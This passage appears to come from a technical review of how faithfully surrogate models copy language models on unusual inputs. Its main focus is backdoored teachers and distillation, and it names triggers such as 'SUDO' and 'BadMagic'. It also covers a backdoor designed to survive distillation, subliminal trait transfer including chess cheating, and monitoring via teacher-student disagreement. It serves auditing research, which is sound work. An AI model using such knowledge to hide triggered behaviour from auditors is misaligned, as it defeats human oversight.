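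The researchers combined the two signs into an "energy score", which adds the reconstruction error, divided by its median on the training data, to a term that grows when rarely used features are active. When half the words contained errors, the average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. When a fifth of the words contained errors, many texts scored within the range of clean ones, so a single score can't reliably identify a mildly unusual input.

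Small changes to the input can still greatly affect the model's output. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in a multiple-choice exam's questions, the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

They also tested 9,938 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and picked out the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active at the end of a successful jailbreak and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Some difference was inevitable because of how the features were chosen, but successful jailbreaks also had more active features overall. These counts don't measure reconstruction error, and they only compare jailbreaks with one another, so they don't show that the autoencoder copies the model less well on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts. They do give a tester some reason to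 include jailbreaks among the unfamiliar inputs.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes how activity in the final layer of language models becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions as inputs get less familiar, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce more widespread activity. This is compatible with the finding that unfamiliar inputs activate more features, because that finding is based on counts of learned features in earlier layers, while the 2026 result is based on the raw activations of the last layer.

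A surrogate can also become outdated when the model changes. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), autoencoders built for a base model accounted for at most 49% of the variance in the activations of a compressed, instruction-following model, and wider autoencoders did no better. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of instruction training and compression.

### What data recent replacement models were tested on

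Replacement models like the one Ameisen and colleagues built now exist for several kinds of network. Hu, Ward and colleagues built one that reproduces what reasoning training changed in a 7-billion-parameter language model (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026). Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced both the attention parts and the MLPs of a chess network (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). *DifFRACT* (2026) covers an image generator.

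| Replacement model | Data used to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Varied prompts that the original answered correctly with under 80% confidence | Top choices match on 50% |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, at each model size | Top choices match on 97.3% to 98.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 million tokens written by the original | Top choices match on 86.4% to 90.8% |
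| Lin and colleagues | A random sample of chess positions | Each replaced part explains over 60% of the variance |
| *DifFRACT* | 512 image prompts | Same composition, but fine details differ |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because Ameisen and colleagues removed easy predictions, on which almost any surrogate would do well. Including such predictions can raise the percentage a lot. In Hu and colleagues' data, a model with none of the reasoning training already matched the original on 60.8% of tokens.

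The 98.7% figure represents 148 matches in 150 prompts. Every prompt came from the same memory system and ended partway through a fixed output format. In one of the three operations, the model only had to choose whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact. The result supports using the replacement model to study those operations, but it doesn't show whether the replacement would still match the original if, for example, someone hid an instruction in a stored memory.

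Hu and colleagues let their replacement model write whole solutions to mathematics and science problems. Its responses were about as long as the original's, and it typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. But these problems resemble the reasoning transcripts used to train it. Lin and colleagues tested the original chess network on puzzles that require checkmate in one to five moves, and its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 70.7% as the puzzles got longer. They tested the replacement layers only on the random sample, but the same puzzles would be a good series of tests on inputs unlike that sample.

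### Does simplifying a model always lose the edge cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that compression necessarily loses edge cases. They reason that much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave most of that complexity out, and the risks often lie in edge cases. In one of the earlier disappointments they cite, researchers found a clear pattern in what activated a neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In another, a group of components that seemed to perform a task in DeepMind's Chinchilla model did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

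In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) addresses a related objection, that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a reason for optimism about the field, but it doesn't deal with edge cases.

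A tester can measure what a surrogate leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams show the transcoder's errors on each prompt as separate "error nodes". These nodes have no inputs, so a diagram doesn't explain where an error came from, but it shows how strongly the error influences the answer. A tester can measure these errors on unfamiliar prompts too. An engineer who still has the original model could calculate the error on every prompt during use and send prompts with large errors to a person.

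Friedman and colleagues' results also suggest that "necessarily" is too strong. A small surrogate can't copy everything, but what it loses depends on how it is built. The surrogate that kept four directions failed on the new structures, whereas the one with one-hot attention handled them and failed only at greater depth.

This reply works only for edge cases that the tester has found or that turn up in use. The size of an error is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because a direction with 1% of the variance can control the output, as in the example with two numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that nobody should assume a surrogate covers the edge cases, but they don't show that it can't cover a particular one.

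### Choosing which shifts to test

The most useful comparisons change one thing at a time. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* for circuits, which are small parts of a model meant to perform a task with the rest switched off. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, each changing only the syntax, complexity or subject matter. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one of the objects. A circuit found using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

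In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the drop was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

A tester can adapt this approach to surrogates as follows:

1. List the ways in which future inputs might differ from the data used to build the surrogate, such as length, language, topic, spelling or type of user. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in which answer is correct for a given input. Only a change in the inputs can affect agreement, because neither system sees the correct answer.
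2. Draw a baseline of fresh inputs from the same source as the building data. For each item on the list, make a test set that differs from the baseline in that respect alone. If programs in a new language are also longer, for instance, match their lengths to the baseline.
3. Test several strengths of each shift, such as errors in 5%, 25% and 50% of words, to see where agreement starts to fall.
4. Resample each test set to find out how large a drop could arise by chance.
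5. Report agreement for every set separately, so that a large familiar set doesn't hide a failure in a small unfamiliar one. Within each set, report it separately for different kinds of output too. It also helps to separate the cases that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

If a surrogate does poorly on a new kind of input, an engineer can add inputs of that kind to the data used to build it. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit built from arithmetic alone failed completely on the box questions, while one built from an equal mixture of the two did well on both. The next test then needs a different kind of unfamiliar input, because the surrogate has now been built using this one.

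Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two change together, as with a long prompt in a new language. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no factors need six test sets, including the baseline, if the tester changes them one at a time, and 32 if the tester covers every combination. A sensible compromise is to change factors one at a time and add the combinations most likely to occur in use. This still won't catch behaviour that depends on a trigger nobody listed.

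## Testing on inputs that trigger hidden behaviour

Researchers test whether surrogates copy behaviour that depends on a trigger by distilling a backdoored model (the teacher) into a surrogate (the student) and giving both the trigger. Because they know the trigger, they can count how often each one misbehaves on inputs that an auditor would struggle to find.

### Six backdoors that students did not inherit

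In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started from six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model. Each was supposed to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained its trigger. The researchers used each one as a teacher and distilled it into a student, a clean Llama 2 chat model, on a public collection of ordinary instructions called Alpaca. The students learned from the teacher's output probabilities as well as its text. Another language model then judged how often teacher and student gave harmful answers to 300 harmful requests.

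| Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Student, no trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 2.7% | 3.0% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Any one of several words | 5.0% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 5.3% | 4.3% | 36.7% | 3.7% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7% | 3.7% | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 12.7% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 2.0% |

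No student gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered requests. In three cases the trigger did not increase the student's rate of harmful answers, and in the other three it increased the rate by at most three percentage points, which could be chance with 300 requests. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the trigger words being rare or absent in the training data.

Without the trigger, the teacher and student were within 1.3 points of each other in five of the six cases. On three standard benchmarks, they were within two points in all six. A tester who relied on these comparisons would have approved most of the students as copies. But the "SUDO" teacher and its student must have disagreed on at least 91.3% of triggered requests, because their rates differed by that much.

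Similar rates are weaker evidence than agreement on each request. If a teacher answers 5.0% of requests and its student answers 4.3%, they may be answering different ones and could disagree on up to 9.3%. The "SUDO" teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without its trigger, a sign of its hidden behaviour that a tester would have noticed only by including harmful requests.

Five of these teachers had fairly weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. Other backdoors do transfer. De Muri and colleagues designed one to survive distillation, and in students it worked on up to about 60% of harmful requests. With one pair of Qwen models, the student showed the harmful behaviour even without the trigger, answering 45.3% of harmful requests compared with 4.3% for the teacher. However, distillation can weaken refusals by itself. Students of a teacher without a backdoor answered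 about 20% of harmful requests after training on mathematics problems.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether the form of the training data matters. Their teachers, from the Qwen and Gemma families, answered normally but refused any request that contained a trigger. The researchers distilled each teacher in four ways. The prompts were either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 requests to continue a number sequence. The student learned either from the teacher's text or from its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. None of the prompts was meant to elicit the backdoor behaviour.

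The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of these prompts.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, questions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
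| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Students trained on text refused 0% to 3% of triggered prompts, about the same as before distillation. Those trained on probabilities over ordinary questions refused 19% to 85.5%, and their refusals still depended on the trigger. The student that reached 85.5% refused only 4% of the same prompts without the trigger. The contrast was smaller with three other triggers. Across all four, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, and those trained on probabilities over questions refused 31%.

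This seems to conflict with the earlier result, because De Muri and colleagues' students also learned from probabilities. Both studies used the same rare word, "BadMagic", as a trigger. It worked on 0.7% of requests in De Muri and colleagues' student and on 11% to 41.5% in Mansurov and colleagues' students trained on probabilities over questions. But Mansurov and colleagues' teachers responded to the trigger almost every time, while De Muri and colleagues' teacher responded in under a quarter of cases. Chat models also already refuse readily, whereas answering harmful requests goes against their training. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once.

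Knowledge of test questions passed from teacher to student more widely than the backdoors did. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on two science exams, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and distilled them in the same four ways. Students' average scores rose in all four, even when they trained only on numbers in text form. The GPQA evidence is weak, because one student trained on numbers from a benchmark-trained teacher got only three more of the 198 questions right than the same student trained on numbers from a clean teacher. The ARC-Challenge evidence is much stronger, with corresponding scores of 56.3% and 47.4%. The Gemma students barely improved on that exam, perhaps because they already did well.

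### Why probabilities can carry a hidden rule

A narrow backdoor rule such as "refuse if the prompt contains this word" hardly changes what a model writes when the word is absent, but it may leave faint traces in the model's probabilities. Suppose a clean model starts its answer to an ordinary question with a refusal once in 10,000 times, and the rule raises this to once in 1,000. A set of 3,000 sampled answers would then contain about three refusals instead of 0.3, a difference that is easy to miss and nearly impossible to learn from. A student trained on the probabilities would get the tenfold difference on every question.

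Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured the difference for a simpler kind of hidden trait. They made a model favour an animal by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. They then had the model write number sequences and trained a student to recover the vector from them. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover it almost exactly when the student had the model's full probabilities, but with only sampled tokens, recovery was still far from complete after tens of thousands of sequences.

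Their explanation is that sampling adds noise, and learning a weak signal magnifies it. Let δ be the size of one component of the vector and λ the sensitivity of the model's outputs to that component. From N sampled tokens, the student in effect observes

λ × δ + random error, where the error has variance λ/N.

To recover δ, training has to undo the multiplication by λ. That also divides the error by λ, so its variance becomes

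(λ/N) / λ² = 1 / (λN).

If the outputs are a hundred times less sensitive to one component than to another, the student needs a hundred times as many tokens to learn the first as well as the second. Full probabilities avoid this problem because they contain no sampling error for low sensitivity to magnify. The derivation assumes a small vector and independent tokens, and it concerns a trait that, unlike a backdoor, is present on every input.

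### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to that trait. In the best-known example, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same base model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of this effect to a single shift in the model's activations. The instruction moves the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. The preference rarely passes between models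 from different families because they represent concepts differently.

A preference of this kind slightly affects everything the teacher writes, so every number sequence contains some evidence of it. A backdoor ideally has no effect until the trigger appears. Mansurov and colleagues say this is why benchmark knowledge passed through sampled text and the backdoors did not.

Even broad traits don't always transfer from teacher to student. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. It found none for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added parameters, not when they trained the whole student.

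But a backdoor can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students from the same base model then learned from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15.0% to 38.8% for individual students) and on none of the others. The teachers' rates were 95.5% and zero.

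Training on sampled text also transferred hidden behaviour, with a differently built teacher and far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million number sequences first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Mansurov and colleagues' students saw only 3,000 examples, so their near-zero results don't show that text is still safe with much more data. A company that distills a model on millions of its answers can't assume that the student won't learn the model's hidden behaviour.

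### A clean surrogate is weak evidence about the model

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor and examines a surrogate instead. If the model is clean, the surrogate passes inspection 99% of the time. If the model has a backdoor, the surrogate probably didn't inherit it and passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

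The inspection has hardly changed the auditor's estimate. Inspecting the surrogate more thoroughly wouldn't help, because it may not contain the hidden behaviour.

Finding a backdoor in the surrogate is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the model has one, because the surrogate may have learned it from its own training data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained students on 3,000 prompts. Of these, 150 contained a trigger, a meaningless two-letter string, and were always answered with the same refusal. Some students had no teacher and learned from answers written by people plus the 150 refusals. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from these examples as from a backdoored teacher. The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher.

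### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a surrogate doesn't inherit a backdoor, its output suggests what the model would have done without one. An auditor with a suspicious input can therefore run both systems on it and treat a disagreement as a sign of hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, described at the start, relies on the same idea.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, describes a formal version. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no. Chance then picks a trigger, and the attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but matches the first on all but a fraction ε of inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can proceed as follows:

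1. Label a random sample of inputs with the function's own answers and train a surrogate on them.
2. Repeat this several times with fresh samples.
3. Take the majority vote of the surrogates on the suspect input, and raise an alarm if the function disagrees with it.

The method relies on triggers being rare, which is also what makes them hard to test for. A small sample is unlikely to contain an input on which the two functions differ, and the vote protects against the occasional sample that does. ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence only if ε is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of the given type, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. A defender with limited computing power can still lose to a cryptographically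 hidden backdoor.

In practice, a surrogate also disagrees with the model for harmless reasons, so the value of an alarm depends on how suspicious the input was to begin with. Suppose the two disagree on 2% of ordinary inputs and 95% of triggered ones:

| Chance of a trigger before the comparison | Chance after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| One in a million (an input picked at random) | About one in 21,000 |
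| 10% (an input that already looks suspicious) | 84% |

The method is much better for examining a few suspect inputs than for screening millions of ordinary ones. Surrogates are also less reliable on unusual inputs, as the bracket experiment showed, so the 2% may be too low for the inputs an auditor wants to check. Disagreement on equally unusual but harmless inputs gives a fairer baseline for judging disagreement on a suspect one.

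An engineer building a surrogate for this purpose doesn't want it to reproduce hidden behaviour, which reverses some of the usual advice. The evidence above suggests that starting from a different base model and training on a moderate amount of sampled text is safer than training on full probabilities. However, the resulting copy is less faithful and raises more false alarms. An engineer who wants a surrogate that behaves like the model, including its faults, should instead train on full probabilities and include suspected triggers among the prompts.

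### How far planted backdoors resemble learned deception

Much of this research stems from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model works out what its training rewards and behaves well until it sees clues that training is over. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's research on models with hidden behaviour, distinguishes this from poisoning, where people deliberately train the behaviour in. Researchers use planted backdoors because naturally deceptive models are hard to collect for distillation.

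ARC justifies the comparison by arguing that the two problems have the same form. A deceptively aligned model acts like a well-behaved one on typical training inputs but differently on rare inputs that contain the right clues, and a backdoored model differs from its clean original in the same way. If a model's outputs on ordinary prompts contain no sign of a behaviour, a surrogate trained on those outputs can't learn the behaviour from them, whether it came from an attacker or from ordinary training.

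ARC also points out that the trigger in its formal game is random, so a fresh sample of inputs will usually avoid it. But a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation, such as whether anyone is testing it. Training a new model from scratch might also recreate the conditions that produced the deception. ARC concludes that its distillation defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy and is unlikely to work well against deceptive alignment.

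Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. The training had changed the models' activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and these changes revealed the topic. An AI agent with access to the changes was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. The paper warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. None of the 33 was a standard trigger backdoor, so the criticism applies less directly to the distillation studies.

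If naturally deceptive models leave fewer traces than planted backdoors, their surrogates will inherit even less, and the experiments understate how much surrogates miss. The experiments could also overstate it, because a deceptive model might have a broad goal that slightly affects everything it writes, and broad traits transfer most easily. Dubiński and colleagues found that a tendency to cheat at chess transferred through number sequences, with students attempting it in 58.3% of games compared with 10.9% for the original model. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether a hidden motive affects ordinary outputs. Backdoor experiments can't settle that, so the transfer rates, from 0% to 85.5%, shouldn't be used as forecasts for deceptive models.

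### Building a test set around a guessed trigger

An auditor who suspects a particular phrase, topic or situation can test it directly on both systems. Sumit and colleagues' study offers a useful design for this. They took 120 instructions and made eight versions of each: one unchanged, one with the trigger, and six with other meaningless strings of the same length in the same position. They sampled eight answers to every version. The table gives the share of answers that were refusals when the string was at the end of the prompt in both training and testing.

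| Model family | System | Trigger | Other strings | No string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Teacher | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| | Student | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama | Teacher | 100.0% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| | Student | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemma | Teacher | 99.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| | Student | 97.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |

Tests on the other strings show that the Llama teacher refuses after most meaningless endings, while its student has learned a much narrower rule. With only the trigger and the unchanged prompts, every student would appear to have copied its teacher's rule. Selectivity, the rate for the trigger minus the average rate for the other strings, is 0.29 for the Llama teacher and 0.91 for its student. The training prompts for these students included the trigger, and when none did, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero.

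Almost any odd ending would have exposed the Qwen teacher, so a tester could have found its hidden behaviour without guessing the exact trigger. In a further test, the trigger was a sentence asking the model to keep the regulatory climate in mind. The teacher also refused about 83% of the time after sentences about other outside circumstances, such as the weather, but only about 7% of the time after requests about the style of the answer. A guess can therefore succeed if it is on roughly the right subject. Most wrong guesses would not have exposed the Gemma teacher, because its trigger was narrower.

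The position of the trigger matters too. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused in 44% to 89% of cases when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused in 85% to 88% of cases when the trigger came at the end, but in only 10% to 14% when it appeared inside the instruction. A tester who put the trigger only inside the instruction would have thought the students had almost none of the hidden behaviour.

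For a guessed trigger, a test could run as follows:

1. List possible triggers together with the behaviour each might switch on. Include situations as well as phrases, such as a date, a user's employer or signs that nobody is watching.
2. Choose base prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear. A trigger for answering harmful requests has no visible effect on a question about cooking.
3. Make an unchanged version of each prompt, versions with the suspected trigger in several positions, and matched versions with harmless alternatives. For a situation, change only the relevant detail, for example the employer's name.
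4. Give all versions to both the model and the surrogate, and sample several answers to each.
5. Score what the answer does, not its exact wording. Mansurov and colleagues' students refused in their own words, so a search for the teacher's refusal sentence found it in 0% of answers, even from the student that refused 85.5% of the time.
6. Train a reference surrogate on the same prompts without the model's answers, to see what the prompts alone can teach.

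Planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model also helps, because it shows whether the test can detect one. If the test misses it, a negative result on the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

With ten suspected triggers, three positions, six alternatives, 120 prompts and eight samples per version, the test needs 201,600 answers from each system, plus 960 for the unchanged prompts. An auditor can reduce this by starting with fewer prompts and following up only the triggers that seem to have an effect. Testing 30 combinations of trigger and position at the usual 5% significance level will also produce one or two false alarms on average, so any apparent effect needs a second test on new prompts. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, with all their versions kept together, as with whole games earlier.

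The pattern of changes helps to show where a behaviour came from:

| Does the trigger change the model more than the alternatives do? | Does it change the surrogate more? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model has a hidden behaviour that the surrogate missed |
| Yes | Yes | The surrogate inherited the behaviour or learned it from triggered examples in its data |
| No | Yes | The surrogate learned the behaviour from its own data, or reacts badly to this input |
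| No | No | The guess is wrong, or the test used the wrong position or base prompts |

If the alternatives change the model's behaviour as much as the suspected trigger does, the trigger may be broader than the auditor guessed. The Qwen teacher would fall in one of the "No" rows, even though it refused 99% of the time after any odd ending and almost never without one. The auditor should therefore also compare every version with the unchanged prompt before concluding that the model has no backdoor.

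## Estimating how often rare disagreements occur

An auditor can test a suspected trigger directly. Even without a suspected trigger, the auditor can try to estimate how often the model and the surrogate will differ in use, including on inputs too rare to appear in a test of practical size.

### What a clean random sample rules out

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random and count the disagreements. Suppose n independent draws contain none. If the true disagreement rate is D, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − D)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

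(1 − D)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − D) ≈ −3. For small D, ln(1 − D) is very close to −D, so

D ≈ 3/n.

If a tester draws n states independently at random and finds no disagreements, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 such draws the bound is 0.03%, so a company that goes on to answer a billion prompts could still see 300,000 disagreements, though the real number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one disagreement in a billion uses would take three billion draws with no disagreements.

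The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test includes a trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probability that 10,000 random draws all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90.5%. The test therefore has about a 9.5% chance of including the trigger at least once, although the trigger would appear about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Chance that 10,000 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
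|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |

The draws must be independent, so if the system acts in sequence, n is the number of rollouts, not steps. The bound applies only to the distribution the tester drew from.

### Importance sampling

A tester can save draws by taking more inputs from places where disagreement is likely, then correcting for having done so. As before, p is the distribution of inputs in use and q the one the tester draws from, here called the proposal. Let d(x) be 1 if the two outputs differ on input x and 0 if they match. Then

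D_p = Σ p(x) × d(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × d(x).

The last sum is an average over draws from q. The tester therefore draws x_1 to x_n from q and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] × d(x_i).

Importance sampling weights each disagreement by p(x)/q(x). The coverage ratio is the largest of these weights, so this method corrects for each input separately instead of applying the worst-case correction to all of them.

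Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is in Welsh, and the model and surrogate disagree on half of the Welsh prompts and on nothing else. The true disagreement rate is 5 per million. A tester draws 1,000 prompts, half of them Welsh and half from all the others. Each Welsh prompt has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The model and surrogate disagree on about 250 of the Welsh prompts, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00002/1,000, which is 5 per million. Its standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 67 million draws to be as precise.

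The tester has to know how common Welsh prompts are, but counting them in the logs takes little compute because it doesn't require running either system.

Suppose the two systems also differ whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase that the tester doesn't know about. The phrase appears in another one in 100,000 prompts, all in English, so the true rate is now 15 per million. The 500 non-Welsh prompts have only a 0.5% chance of including the phrase. In the other 99.5% of tests, the estimate stays near 5 per million, a third of the true rate, and the standard error is too small to reveal the problem. In the remaining 0.5%, a single triggered prompt with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,000 per million. Over many repetitions the estimates average 15 per million, as the formula implies, but hardly any single estimate is close to that. If the tester had drawn only Welsh prompts,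 the average would also have been wrong, because none of them could contain the phrase.

The ideal proposal would draw only inputs on which the outputs differ, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every weight would then equal D_p, and one draw would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires knowing where all the disagreements are. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the practical difficulty that the proposal has to cover the rare inputs broadly, whereas someone who only wants an example can concentrate on whichever kind is easiest to find.

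### Input search and extrapolation

Recent studies of rare events in language models estimate how often one model does something unusual, not how often two systems differ. A tester who uses their methods to estimate disagreement has to justify applying them to two systems.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the general problem, which they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a given distribution of inputs, when the property is so rare that random sampling would probably never find a case.

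Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating the probability of a rare event in language models with one, two and four layers. The event was the model choosing a particular token, picked in advance, as the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each source, and they kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

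Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to its average effect on the target's score. The second moves randomly between complete inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The second method did better on the larger models, and the first, which is simpler, on the smaller ones.

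The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, so they can give an estimate even if the event never occurs in the sample. The better one records the final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and assumes that the parts vary independently. It then combines the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 10,000. In the sample, each part is that large on about 6.5 inputs, and probably no input has both. Recombining the parts gives about 43 artificial cases with both, out of 4.3 billion, so the estimate is one in 100 million. If the two parts tend to be large together, this estimate is too low.

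Both search methods beat this extrapolation, which beat random sampling. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same number. The experiments used very small models and single-token outputs, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about is likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world.

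Their ranking also depended on adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, because many estimates were exactly zero and their scoring formula can't handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero, while the extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high.

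### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method, an example of adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If L_1, L_2 and so on are increasingly strict conditions that end in the event itself, then

P(event) = P(L_1) × P(L_2 given L_1) × P(L_3 given L_2) × …

Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method works as follows:

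1. Draw a random collection of cases and score each by how close it comes to the event.
2. Keep the cases with the highest scores and note what fraction they are.
3. Make randomly altered copies of them, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the cutoff.
4. Repeat until enough cases reach the event, then multiply the fractions together.

Parulekar and Liu apply these steps to activations instead of text. They fit a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and explore its extremes. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, their estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the older methods, but varied more from token to token than extrapolation's. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally in the score, the new method came first on two of the three models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the third. When underestimates were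 penalized heavily, extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

An auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low. But the extrapolation isn't designed to overestimate, so it may not do so on another model. The new method has a similar weakness because it measures probabilities under the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes.

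*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies the same staged approach to models that are accessible only through queries. Its method, RARETRAP, needs a measure of each response's severity, for which the paper uses length and amount of repetition. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most severe responses, generates 900 variations on those, and repeats the process.

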